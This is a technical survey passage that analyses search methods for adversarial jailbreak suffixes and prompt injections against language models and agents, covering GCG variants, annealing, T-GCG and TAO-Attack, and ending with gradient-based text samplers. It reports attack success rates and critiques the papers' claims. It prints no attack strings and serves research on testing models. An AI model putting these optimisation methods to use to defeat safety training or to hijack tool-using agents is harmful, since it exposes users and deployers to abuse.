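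Choosing a varied set of candidates also helps. When Nurlanov and colleagues chose all 100 candidates by lowest loss, many of the suffixes were near-copies from the same local minimum, and about 78% of requests had a successful suffix at the screening stage. Mixing low-loss and randomly timed candidates raised this to 86%. The token-forcing loss is a proxy, and the suffix with the lowest loss is evidently often not the one that works.

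#### Random proposals against AI agents

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran a similar test on AI agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to send email or move money. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an incoming message. Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a simulated environment that checks whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction. Their version of GCG searched for 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it, with 256 candidates per step for 800 steps.

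They then replaced the gradient's proposals with random ones and kept every other setting the same. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, on tasks involving office documents and workplace chat, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient proposals about 25%. With four independent runs per task, at least one run succeeded on about 67% of tasks with random proposals and 50% with gradient proposals.

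This result makes it unlikely that the gradient gave GCG a large advantage here, but it doesn't show that the gradient does harm. The two groups of tasks contain 40 pairings of a user's task with a planted instruction, so 67% and 50% amount to about 27 and 20 pairings. Differences of this size arise fairly often by chance.

Hofer and colleagues also tried surrounding the instruction with random tokens and running no search, as in the first row of the table. GCG clearly beat this baseline on the full set of tasks, so search helped, even though the gradient apparently did not improve it. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the loss surface is too irregular for local slopes to help much, and they cite RAILS as further evidence.

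Some of the attacks succeed without optimised tokens. The planted instruction alone worked about 25% of the time on the chat tasks and almost never on the office tasks, or roughly 13% averaged over the two groups. Both searches started from that level, so only part of their headline success rates depends on the quality of the proposals.

#### What these comparisons leave open

Nurlanov and colleagues allowed about 250,000 evaluations, and Hofer and colleagues allowed 204,800. Faster-GCG's results suggest that the quality of proposals matters least at budgets this large. The gradient could help much more in a search limited to a tenth as many evaluations. Testing this would require running random and gradient proposals at several budgets and comparing the losses as well as the success rates.

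Random proposals are also the right baseline for methods that approximate the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, for instance, gives GCG a predicted gradient to save computation. If a search does as well with the prediction as with the true gradient, the prediction may be accurate, or the search may not depend much on the gradient. A blind-random baseline, which proposes swaps without any gradient, distinguishes these explanations. If the baseline does just as well, the accuracy of the prediction hardly matters.

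### Momentum and averaging

Another way to get better proposals is to combine several gradients. Momentum, which Zhang and Wei added to GCG under the name MAC, keeps a running average M of past gradients and uses it in place of the latest one to draw up the lists. A common form of the update is

M ← μM + (1 − μ)G,

where G is the gradient at the current suffix and μ is a number between 0 and 1. With μ = 0.9, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average, and each older one counts for 10% less than the one after it.

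The average fluctuates less than the individual gradients do. If each gradient were the same signal plus independent noise, averaging would multiply the standard deviation of the noise by √((1 − μ)/(1 + μ)), which is less than a quarter for μ = 0.9. The average also responds more slowly when a slope changes for good. With the same μ, it reflects only a tenth of the change at the first step and takes seven steps to reflect half.

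Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the gradient fluctuates. With one prompt and one target, there is no sampling noise to remove, and the slopes jump from step to step because the suffix changes. These jumps can be informative. Suppose "guten Morgen" would work well in the suffix, and the search has just replaced "good" with "guten". The slope for "Morgen" at the next position may now be much better than before, but an average dominated by older suffixes would barely change. Momentum might still help if a token that looks good from several recent suffixes is a safer choice than one that looks good only from the latest.

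Momentum had a small measured effect in this setting. In the tests in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, MAC, which adds momentum to GCG, succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 54% for GCG, a gain of one request out of 50. It took 503 steps on average instead of 510. Adding MAGIC's changes to MAC raised its success rate to 70%, slightly less than the 74% those changes achieved without momentum.

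Momentum has a clearer purpose when the search uses a different prompt at each step, as Zhang and Wei's search for shared suffixes did. The gradients then differ partly because the prompts do, and averaging them over recent steps gives a result closer to the gradient for the whole set of prompts. If the average covers far fewer steps than there are prompts, it still gives too much weight to the latest few. Zhang and Wei's results varied too much between suffixes to show whether momentum helps here.

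A search can avoid the delay by averaging gradients from several prompts, all taken at the current suffix. Averaging over m randomly chosen prompts reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √m. This takes far more computation, because the search also has to measure each candidate's loss on all m prompts. When Hofer and colleagues optimised one injection for 18 training tasks together, a run took about 21.9 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for a single task.

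The shared injections succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, slightly more often than those optimised for one specific task (23.0%), even though a shared injection cannot exploit the details of any one task. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over many tasks may help the search escape local optima. A swap that looks bad for one task can look good on average, so the search can move on from a suffix where a single-task search would be stuck.

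## Does accepting worse prompts help the search escape?

Averaging over many tasks can free a stuck search because it changes the loss function. A search can also keep the same loss function and sometimes accept a swap that raises the loss. Plain GCG already does this incidentally, when every candidate in a step is worse than the current prompt. Simulated annealing includes it by design, with a temperature that sets how often the search accepts an increase of a given size.

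### The Metropolis rule

The acceptance rule comes from physics. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, wanted to compute properties such as pressure for a substance made of a few hundred interacting particles. Averaging over randomly drawn arrangements was impractical, because in a dense substance almost every random arrangement has such a high energy that it hardly ever occurs. They therefore started from one arrangement and changed it a little at a time:

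1. Move one particle by a small random amount and compute the change in energy, ΔE.
2. If the energy falls, keep the move.
3. If the energy rises, keep the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. Otherwise put the particle back, and count the old arrangement once more in the averages.

Metropolis and colleagues proved that, after enough moves, the chance of finding the system in an arrangement with energy E becomes proportional to exp(−E/kT). The proof assumes that every arrangement can be reached from every other and that each proposed move is as likely as its reverse. They pointed out that it doesn't show how long this takes. Their published calculation used hard discs that could not overlap, so every move was either allowed or forbidden and the exponential was not needed.

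Thirty years later, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, replaced the energy with any quantity an engineer wants to minimise. They used the method to lay out and wire computers and to find short routes through up to several thousand cities. The name refers to annealing in metalwork, where slow cooling lets a hot solid settle into a low-energy structure. The search likewise starts at a high temperature, where it accepts many bad moves, and gradually lowers the temperature.

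For suffixes, the energy is the token-forcing loss. The search proposes one random swap, measures the change in loss Δ, and accepts the swap with probability

min(1, exp(−Δ/T)).

At temperature 0.1, the search accepts a rise of 0.2 with probability exp(−2) = 0.135, or about one such swap in seven. At temperature 1 it would accept 82% of them, and at temperature 0.02 about one in 22,000.

The loss is a negative log-probability, so a swap that raises it by Δ makes the target exp(−Δ) times as likely as before. For a rise of 0.2, this factor is 0.82. At temperature 1, the search accepts the swap with probability exp(−Δ), and at temperature 0.1 with that probability raised to the tenth power.

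### Escaping from AA

In the invented table of nine suffixes, a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at AA and miss the best suffix, CC. Leaving AA requires accepting a rise in loss of at least 0.6 (through AC), while leaving CC requires a rise of at least 2.1. The table below shows what happens at three fixed temperatures if the search proposes each of the four possible swaps equally often.

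| Temperature | Average steps before leaving AA | Average steps before leaving CC | Long-run share of time at CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 11 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 18 | 2,400 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 4.6 billion | over 99.99% |

At temperature 1 the search leaves AA almost at once, but it also keeps leaving CC. At 0.1 it would almost never leave CC, but it may take thousands of steps to get there. A search that moves from AA to AC is also about as likely to return to AA as to go on to CC, since both moves lower the loss. The middle temperature works well here because it makes a rise of 0.6 fairly easy and a rise of 2.1 hard.

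Someone who knew the heights of these barriers could choose that temperature in advance. Cooling avoids the need to know them, because the search passes through a range of temperatures and each barrier becomes hard to cross at a different one. Ideally, the search has left the shallow traps before it becomes too cold to leave the deep ones.

GCG's rule does not favor deep minima in this way, so the search leaves CC as readily as AA. If the search records the best suffix it has found, leaving CC only wastes time.

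### How slowly must the search cool?

If the temperature falls too fast, the search can freeze in a poor local optimum. Hajek found the exact limit in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). For the schedule

T(t) = c / ln(1 + t),

where t counts the steps, the probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least as large as the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest total climb that lets the search reach somewhere lower. In the table of nine suffixes, AA is the only local minimum apart from CC, and its depth is 0.6, so c must be at least 0.6.

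The reason lies in how often the search gets a chance to escape. At step t, the search accepts a climb of height d with probability

exp(−d/T(t)) = (1 + t)^(−d/c).

If c is at least d, these probabilities add up to infinity over an endless search, so however long the search has been stuck, it still has a realistic chance of escaping. If c is smaller, the sum is finite. With c = 0.3, the acceptance probabilities for the step from AA to AC add up to 0.64. Even counting the other three exits, a search that starts at AA under this schedule has roughly a three-in-four chance of staying there forever.

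Besides slow cooling, Hajek's theorem has two other conditions. The search must be able to get from any suffix to any other, and if it can do so without the loss rising above some level, it must be able to get back without exceeding that level. Both conditions hold if every single-token swap is equally likely to be proposed. They may fail if the swaps come from a gradient-based list, because the list can include token b while a is in place but omit a once b has replaced it.

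For a real model, nobody knows the constant c that the theorem requires, since finding the deepest local minimum would be at least as hard as the original search. If c = 1 were enough, which is optimistic, the temperature T = 1/ln t would fall to 0.05 when ln t = 20, after about 485 million steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif's graphics card would need about 79 days for that many loss evaluations. It reached that speed by testing hundreds of candidates at once, which the Metropolis rule doesn't allow because it needs the result of one swap before proposing the next. At a temperature of 0.05, the search would still accept about one in 55 swaps that raise the loss by 0.2.

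If the deepest trap required c = 2, reaching the same temperature would take e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) steps, or roughly 100 million years at the same speed.

Practical searches therefore cool much faster. Multiplying the temperature by 0.96 at every step takes it from 1 to 0.05 in 74 steps. Under any such schedule the escape probabilities have a finite sum, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. A fast-cooled search may still find a good suffix within its budget, but only experiments can show whether it does.

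In any case, the guarantee is a weak reason to accept worse prompts. Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* that pure random search, which draws every point afresh and keeps the best, also converges to a global minimum under mild conditions, though the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They add that the guarantees for annealing in continuous spaces, where the search adds random (Langevin) noise to gradient steps, have limited practical impact because they hold only in the limit.

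### Two kinds of temperature

Several recent prompt search methods have a temperature, but the word refers to two different settings. A proposal temperature affects which swaps the search tests, while an acceptance temperature affects which tested swap it adopts after it has measured the losses.

Proposal temperatures usually work through a softmax over the gradient's estimates, as Faster-GCG's does. If the estimated drop in loss is 3 for one token and 2 for another, a temperature of 0.5 makes the first about 7.4 times as likely to be tested, while a temperature of 2 makes it only 1.6 times as likely.

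*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* introduced T-GCG, a variant with both kinds of temperature. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only a proposal temperature. The table compares these methods with GCG and with annealing as described above.

| Method | How it draws the swaps to test | How it picks the next incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Uniformly from each position's list | Takes the candidate with the lowest loss |
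| Metropolis annealing | Uniformly from all single swaps | Compares one candidate with the incumbent, at temperature T |
| TAO-Attack | Favours larger estimated improvements, at temperature γ | Takes the candidate with the lowest loss |
| T-GCG | Favours better gradient scores, at temperature T₁ | Favours lower losses, at temperature T₂ |

Raising the proposal temperature makes the candidates more varied, but the search still adopts the best one it tests, so the loss falls whenever a tested candidate improves on the current prompt. Only an acceptance temperature can make the search pass over such a candidate.

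### T-GCG: an experiment with both temperatures

At each position, T-GCG draws 256 tokens with probability proportional to exp(−G/T₁), where G is the token's one-hot gradient. It then makes 100 candidates by choosing positions and listed tokens at random, as GCG does, and measures their losses. Finally, it picks the next incumbent at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−(ℓ(candidate) − ℓ(best candidate))/T₂).

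T-GCG's selection rule differs from the Metropolis rule because it compares each candidate with the best candidate rather than with the incumbent. Like GCG, it therefore always moves to one of the candidates, even if all 100 are worse than the incumbent. Setting T₂ close to zero gives GCG's selection rule. T-GCG is therefore better described as a noisier GCG than as simulated annealing, and Hajek's theorem does not apply to it.

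The first temperature starts at 0.01 and falls by 4% per step, to about 0.000003 after 200 steps. The second is the current loss multiplied by a constant α of either 0.005 or 0.01, so it falls only if the loss does.

These acceptance temperatures are very low. With α = 0.005, a candidate whose loss exceeds the best by 1% of the current loss gets 0.135 times the best candidate's weight, and one that exceeds it by 10% gets about two billionths of that weight. In the table of nine suffixes, T-GCG at this setting would almost always make the same choices as GCG. On a real model, it can choose differently when many candidates are nearly tied.

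*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tested plain GCG on three models, with up to 20 billion parameters, but reported T-GCG results only for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta. The searches used requests from AdvBench, a standard set that a chatbot should refuse, and each was run with ten random seeds. Each search evaluated 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, for a total of 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the original GCG budget. Improvements to a search ought to be visible at a budget this small.

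A phrase check counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". OpenAI's model GPT-4o separately judged whether the answer was actually harmful. The table gives average success rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Search | Phrase check | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

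T-GCG gains about five points on the phrase check but trails by two points when GPT-4o judges the content. If the standard deviations describe the ten seeds, the five-point gain is about twice its standard error. This is suggestive at best, particularly since the gain comes from the better of two settings. The two-point deficit is well within chance.

The drop at α = 0.01 is harder to dismiss. Under GPT-4o, this setting did eight points worse than GCG, about five times the standard error, and six points worse than α = 0.005. The comparison with α = 0.005 is more useful for judging acceptance because those two runs differ only in T₂, whereas T-GCG and GCG differ in both temperatures. It suggests that accepting worse candidates more often harmed the search at this budget.

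The paper suggests that tuning α could raise success rates significantly, but its results give little reason to expect this from larger values, and smaller values bring the selection rule closer to GCG's. An answer can avoid a stock apology without resembling the target, so the higher phrase-check rate is not enough to show that the answers came closer to the target. The paper draws that conclusion but reports no losses that would test it. The choice of judge affects the success rate far more than the temperature does here. For plain GCG on the same model and requests, changing the judge changes the rate by almost 29 points.

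#### Is plain GCG deterministic?

The paper motivates T-GCG by describing token selection and suffix selection in plain GCG as "fully deterministic", and it calls plain GCG a deterministic baseline. GCG's shortlists and final choice are deterministic, but it draws candidates at random between those two steps.

T-GCG keeps this random step from GCG unchanged. In the paper, plain GCG's results also vary across ten seeds, whereas a deterministic search from a fixed start would have found the same suffix every time. The experiment therefore compares a random search that sometimes accepts a higher loss with a more random version of the same search. It can't show how either would compare with a search that never accepts a higher loss.

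### What TAO-Attack's analysis proves

Xu and colleagues analyse a proposal temperature mathematically. Like Faster-GCG, their method is meant to correct the estimate's bias towards distant tokens. Suppose the gradient at the current token is (0, −1) and there are two possible replacements. One is displaced by (0.1, 0.5), almost straight downhill, and has an estimated improvement of 0.5. The other is displaced by (3, 1), mostly sideways, and has an estimated improvement of 1. GCG ranks the second higher because it is farther away.

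TAO-Attack first ranks tokens by direction alone, using the cosine of the angle between each displacement and the downhill direction (0.98 and 0.32 in the example), and keeps the k highest-ranked. It then draws from these tokens with probability proportional to exp(S/γ), where S is the estimated improvement and γ is the temperature. In the main experiments, k was 256 and γ was 0.5.

#### The bounds

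The analysis covers one random swap at one position. It assumes that the slope of the loss changes at a limited rate as the embedding moves. Formally, for some constant L and every displacement Δ,

ℓ(e + Δ) ≤ ℓ(e) + g · Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖²,

where e is the current embedding and g is the gradient there. It also assumes that all k tokens point at least partly downhill, so that the smallest of their cosines, η, is positive.

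A token with estimated improvement S can then be no farther away than S/(‖g‖η). Putting this distance into the inequality and averaging over the random draw gives

expected fall in loss ≥ E[S] − (L / (2‖g‖²η²)) E[S²],

where E[ ] stands for the average over the draw. The first term is the improvement that the gradient predicts, and the second allows for curvature. Better-aligned tokens have a larger η and so a smaller allowance.

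Temperature enters through a second bound. If S_max is the largest estimated improvement among the k tokens, then

E[S] ≥ S_max − γ ln k.

Drawing at random instead of always taking the top-ranked token therefore lowers the estimated improvement by at most γ ln k. Xu and colleagues combine the two bounds to show that the expected loss falls whenever S_max − γ ln k is larger than the allowance for curvature.

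The bound on variability is

Var[S] ≤ ¼‖g‖²(R_max − ηR_min)²,

where R_max and R_min are the distances to the farthest and nearest of the k tokens. A larger η lowers this limit for given distances. The temperature does not appear in it, and it limits the spread of the estimates, not of the true losses or of the results of different runs.

#### How much the bounds promise

With the published settings, γ ln k is 0.5 × ln 256, or about 2.8. The condition for progress can hold only if the predicted drop in loss from the gradient is more than 2.8 for some token, which would make the target over 16 times as likely. Once the loss is below 2.8, no swap can lower it that much, so the condition could hold only where the gradient overestimates the best swap. The bound allows for the worst case, and drawing at random may do much less harm in practice.

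Xu and colleagues conclude that a lower temperature makes it easier to guarantee progress. This would follow if the curvature allowance stayed the same, but it includes E[S²], which tends to grow as the temperature falls and the search selects tokens with large estimates more often.

The earlier example with the loss 3 − 4s + 5s² shows how this can go wrong. Its three tokens have estimated improvements of 0.8, 2 and 4, but the middle token actually lowers the loss most and the farthest raises it. The direction filter keeps all three because each points straight downhill. At γ = 0.5, the search draws the farthest token 98% of the time, and the loss rises by 0.97 on average. Drawing the three tokens equally often would lower the loss by 0.12 on average. A high enough temperature therefore does bring progress in this example, even though the condition for progress fails at every temperature.

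The analysis assumes a single random swap, but the real algorithm draws a pool of 256 candidates, about 13 for each of 20 positions, measures their losses and adopts the best. In the example, 13 draws would include the middle token about one time in five, and the search would then choose it. The real algorithm is therefore better than a single random swap, but the analysis doesn't show by how much.

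The smoothness assumption is harder to check because it describes how the loss changes as embeddings move continuously, whereas the search jumps between real tokens. Nobody has supplied a value of L for these models either. If L is large, the curvature allowance exceeds the predicted improvement for all but the shortest jumps. Li and colleagues found that estimated and measured losses agreed poorly for GCG, which suggests that this may often happen.

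Even where the bounds hold, they cover only one step. They don't show that the search reaches a local optimum, how many steps it needs or when it should stop. They also don't help a search that is already stuck. At a single-swap local optimum, the expected improvement cannot be positive, and escaping requires a rise in loss, which the analysis counts as failure. TAO-Attack also changes its loss function during the search, depending on how the model responds, so a series of steps that each lower the current loss may not lower any one loss overall.

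#### What the experiments add

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG with uniform draws succeeded on 55% of requests and took 702 steps on average. Replacing the uniform draws with a softmax left the success rate at 55% and lowered the average to 687 steps. Adding the direction filter raised the success rate to 65% and lowered the average to 620 steps. The success rates are all multiples of five, which suggests that the test used 20 requests, so the filter's gain would be two more successes.

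The softmax result agrees with the test of Faster-GCG without its distance penalty, where favouring the top of the list barely changed the loss. Changing the loss function made the largest difference for TAO-Attack, raising the success rate from 65% to 100% and cutting the average number of steps to 261.

They also ran the complete method at three values of the temperature γ. It succeeded on 95% of requests at 0.4, 100% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.6, taking an average of 268, 243 and 291 steps. These success rates differ by only one request out of 20, and the range of temperatures is too narrow to show what happens when proposals become nearly uniform or nearly greedy.

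## What do gradient-guided samplers guarantee?

An annealing search lowers its temperature to finish at one good suffix. If the temperature T stays fixed, the same search becomes a sampler, meant to draw suffixes from a known distribution. Several methods use gradients to speed up such sampling and have proofs that GCG lacks, but the versions built for text often omit the steps those proofs depend on.

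The target distribution has the form that Metropolis and colleagues derived, with the loss in place of the energy:

π(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all suffixes. Nobody can compute Z for 10⁹⁰ suffixes, but a sampler needs only ratios such as π(y)/π(x), in which Z cancels. In the table of nine suffixes, with T = 1, π gives CC a probability of 55%, AA 12%, and the other seven between 3% and 7% each.

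The probability that the model produces the target after suffix x is exp(−ℓ(x)). So if someone picks a suffix uniformly at random and the model then produces the target, Bayes' rule implies that π(x) at T = 1 is the probability that the suffix was x.

Most samples from this distribution could still be poor suffixes. Suppose one of the 10⁹⁰ suffixes has a loss of 0 and all the others have a loss of 50. At T = 1, a sample is about 10⁶⁸ times more likely to be one of the poor suffixes than the good one. The good suffix is more likely than all the others combined only when T is below about 0.24. As Jordana and colleagues note, lowering the temperature concentrates the distribution on the global minima.

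### Langevin dynamics

For continuous vectors, the standard gradient-based sampler is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent:

x′ = x − (α/2T)∇ℓ(x) + √α ξ.

Here α is the step size, ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient, and ξ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the noise, the chain would settle in a nearby local minimum. The noise also sets the temperature T. Halving the noise without changing the gradient term makes the chain behave as if T were a quarter as large.

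The update samples correctly only if the loss is smooth and exp(−ℓ/T) has a finite total over the whole space. Without a finite total, the chain can drift to infinity. The step size must also shrink towards zero, unless an accept-or-reject step corrects the error from finite steps. For the loss s²/2 at T = 1, the correct distribution has variance 1, but the uncorrected chain with fixed step size α settles at a variance of 1/(1 − α/4), which is 1.03 for α = 0.1 and 2 for α = 2.

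### Detailed balance

Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, set out what a sampler over a finite set of texts needs. The chain must be ergodic, meaning that from any start it can be at any text after enough steps. The target distribution must also be stationary, so that a chain that has reached it stays there. The usual way to secure the second property is detailed balance:

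π(x) p(y | x) = π(y) p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step. In the long run, the chain then moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x.

The Metropolis rule achieves this when each swap is as likely to be proposed as its reverse. Gradient-guided proposals are lopsided, so they need the more general Metropolis–Hastings rule. If q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x, the sampler accepts y with probability

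min(1, π(y) q(x | y) / (π(x) q(y | x))).

The rule always rejects a move whose reverse can't be proposed. GCG's shortlists can allow a swap but not its reverse, so they would cause many such rejections. A softmax over the whole vocabulary avoids the problem by giving every swap a nonzero probability of being proposed.

### Locally informed proposals

*Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (Zanella, 2017) works out how strongly a sampler should favour better neighbours. Its solution is to propose each neighbour y in proportion to the square root of π(y). Using π(y) itself favours better neighbours too strongly when moves are small, and a chain that accepts every such proposal settles close to π² instead of π. More generally, weighting neighbours by g(π(y)/π(x)) gives the correct small-move limit exactly when g(t) = t·g(1/t). The functions √t and t/(1 + t) satisfy this condition,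 but g(t) = t does not.

The acceptance probability for the square root is short to derive. Let Δ = ℓ(y) − ℓ(x), and let N(x) be the sum of the weights of all of x's neighbours. Then

q(y | x) = exp(−Δ/2T) / N(x),

q(x | y) = exp(Δ/2T) / N(y), and

π(y)/π(x) = exp(−Δ/T).

In the Metropolis–Hastings rule, the exponentials cancel, leaving an acceptance probability of min(1, N(x)/N(y)). If x and y have similar surroundings, this ratio is close to 1 and the sampler accepts almost every proposal. The theory also fixes the proposal temperature at 2T, which is a tunable setting in Faster-GCG and TAO-Attack.

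Zanella proved that such balanced weights are the most efficient choice in large problems, provided that one move hardly changes N. Language may well violate this condition, because one new token can change which other tokens fit. The table of nine suffixes shows what can happen then. At T = 1, the square-root sampler leaves AA after 2.2 steps on average, slightly sooner than plain Metropolis sampling, which takes 2.6. At T = 0.1, the square-root sampler takes about 7,200 steps and plain Metropolis about 1,500. From AA, the square-root sampler usually proposes AC, which lies between AA and CC. But from AC it would almost always propose CC and hardly ever AA, so the correction accepts the move to AC only about twice in a million tries.

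### Gibbs-with-Gradients

Zanella's proposal needs the true loss of every neighbour, which for a 20-token suffix means about 640,000 model runs per step. Gibbs-with-Gradients, which Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, introduced, replaces those losses with the first-order estimate that HotFlip and GCG use. It proposes replacing token a with b at position i with probability proportional to

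exp(−[G(i, b) − G(i, a)] / 2T).

The sampler then measures the true loss of the proposed suffix, computes a gradient there to find the probability of the reverse move, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Bad loss estimates therefore slow the sampler but do not change its long-run distribution.

Grathwohl and colleagues proved that the method is at least c times as efficient per step as the exact version, apart from a small extra term in one of their two measures of efficiency. The factor is c = exp(−LD²/2), where D is the longest distance a move covers and L limits how fast the gradient of ℓ/T changes. For a magnetic lattice model from physics, they obtained c = 0.67. A token swap moves a one-hot vector by √2, so c = exp(−L). If L were 10, the method could be about 22,000 times less efficient per step than the exact version and still satisfy the guarantee.

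#### An example with three tokens

Suppose one suffix position can hold one of three tokens, "red", "green" or "blue", which lie at s = 0, 0.5 and 1 on the curve ℓ(s) = 3 − 4s + 5s² used earlier. Their losses are 3, 2.25 and 4. At T = 1, the target distribution gives them probabilities of 28.7%, 60.7% and 10.6%.

The sampler starts at "red", where the slope is −4. The estimated change in loss is −2 for "green" and −4 for "blue", so the weights are e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The sampler therefore proposes "blue" 73% of the time, although "blue" is the worst of the three.

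The correction now has to compare this with the reverse move. At "blue" the slope is 6, and the same calculation gives an 82% chance of proposing "red". The ratio π(blue)/π(red) is e⁻¹ = 0.37, so the acceptance probability is

0.37 × 0.82 / 0.73 ≈ 0.41.

A proposal to move from "red" to "green" would always be accepted, because its ratio is 4.9. The reverse move is accepted only 20% of the time. With these corrections, the chain visits all three tokens at exactly the target frequencies. Without them, it would spend 43% of its time at "red", 38% at "blue" and only 19% at "green", the best token.

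### The discrete Langevin proposal

Zanella's method usually changes one position per step. *Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces* (2022) gives the reason: the method has to consider every neighbour, so the neighbourhood must stay small. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, found a way to change many positions at once. They took the bell curve from which Langevin dynamics draws its next point and evaluated it only at the allowed discrete points. Expanding the square in its formula gives

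q(y | x) ∝ exp(−∇ℓ(x)·(y − x)/2T − ‖y − x‖²/2α).

The first term is the weight from Gibbs-with-Gradients, and the second penalises long jumps. Both are sums over positions, so the sampler can use a single gradient to draw a new token at every position independently.

Zhang and colleagues offer the proposal with or without the Metropolis–Hastings step. For quadratic losses, they proved that the chain without this step approaches the right distribution as α shrinks. The estimates for a move and its reverse are wrong by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the acceptance ratio. This leaves only the normalising sums, which become nearly equal when α is small and the chain mostly stays put. The three-token example has a quadratic loss, so it shows both the greater accuracy and the slower movement that come with a smaller α.

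| Uncorrected sampler | Time at "red" | Time at "green" | Time at "blue" | Average steps before leaving "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 28.7% | 60.7% | 10.6% | – |
| Gibbs-with-Gradients proposal | 43.0% | 18.6% | 38.4% | 1 |
| Discrete Langevin, α = 0.1 | 30.0% | 55.3% | 14.6% | 2.7 |
| Discrete Langevin, α = 0.05 | 29.1% | 58.9% | 12.0% | 6.9 |
| Discrete Langevin, α = 0.01 | 28.7% | 60.7% | 10.6% | 130,000 |

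Du and colleagues proved that this slowdown applies to quadratic losses in general, and that the number of steps the uncorrected chain needs grows exponentially in 1/α. Avoiding the correction by taking tiny steps is therefore impractical.

For other losses, Zhang and colleagues' error bound grows exponentially with the gradient's deviation from linearity, which could be large for a language model. They also constructed a case with two allowed points where the gradient is zero at both but the probabilities differ. An uncorrected sampler visits the two equally often, while a corrected one measures their losses and visits them at the right frequencies, even though the gradient doesn't indicate which is more probable.

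Changing several tokens together should in principle help with traps like AA. Du and colleagues found that their text sampler, p-NCG, often changed several tokens early on, when the text was random. But near convergence it proposed at most one change per step, and about 15% of the time it proposed none. They therefore switched at that stage to a second sampler, GwL, which always proposes changing exactly one token.

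### Langevin methods for text

Earlier text samplers kept Langevin dynamics continuous and used other methods to turn the vectors into tokens. They were designed for ordinary writing tasks, where the sampler produces the whole text and the quantity to minimise, called the energy, combines fluency with constraints such as a required topic.

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) runs Langevin dynamics on relaxed tokens, with one adjustable score for every vocabulary entry at every position. After the last step, the method goes through the positions in order and picks the highest-scoring token from the language model's k most likely tokens at each one. Because of this rounding, even a perfect sample of the scores would not give a correct sample of text. The Langevin chain also samples from a density over all vectors, which can be quite different from the distribution over real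 texts even though both have the same formula.

COLD's noise also departs from the theory. Qin and colleagues cite a convergence result that requires the right amount of noise and a shrinking step size. In one main experiment they kept the step size at 0.1, and their usual schedule lowered the noise level from 1 to 0.01. If those levels are standard deviations, the effective temperature falls from 5 to 0.0005, so by the end the method is very close to gradient descent.

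*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which applies the Langevin update to token embeddings and moves each result to the nearest real token after every step. This projection ensures that MuCoLa always holds real text, but it breaks detailed balance, and MuCoLa has no accept-or-reject step to correct this. Adding one would require the probability that the noise carries a vector into the region around a given token, an integral over hundreds of dimensions that Du and colleagues consider infeasible to compute. MuCoLa also lowers its noise towards zero during the run, which gradually turns it from a sampler into an optimiser.

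*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) divides the embedding space into cells, each containing the points closest to one token, and spreads the token's probability over its cell. The sampler moves like a particle with momentum. At a boundary where the energy rises, the particle crosses if it is moving fast enough and otherwise bounces back. An accept-or-reject step follows.

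This scheme is correct if the sampler uses the volume of each cell, weighted by a bell curve. Those volumes are again infeasible to compute, so Amini and colleagues assumed they are equal. If one cell's weighted volume is ten times another's, its token receives ten times too much probability relative to the other.

Du and colleagues checked these methods on a toy language model with two tokens, where they could calculate the correct distribution. COLD ended far from it. MuCoLa came fairly close at some step sizes but never matched it. Structured Voronoi Sampling was correct, but only because the toy model's two cells are the same size.

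#### Results on constrained writing

In one shared test, a version of GPT-2 trained on restaurant descriptions had to write about a given type of food, and a separate classifier checked whether it did. Perplexity is lower when the language model assigns the text a higher probability, which usually means the text is more fluent. The last column gives the share of word pairs that are distinct, a measure of diversity.

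| Method | Correct food type | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 12% | 5.1 | 0.56 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 0.40 |
| Uncorrected Langevin with Voronoi cells | 91% | 14.3 | 0.39 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 0.37 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99% | 5.2 | 0.44 |

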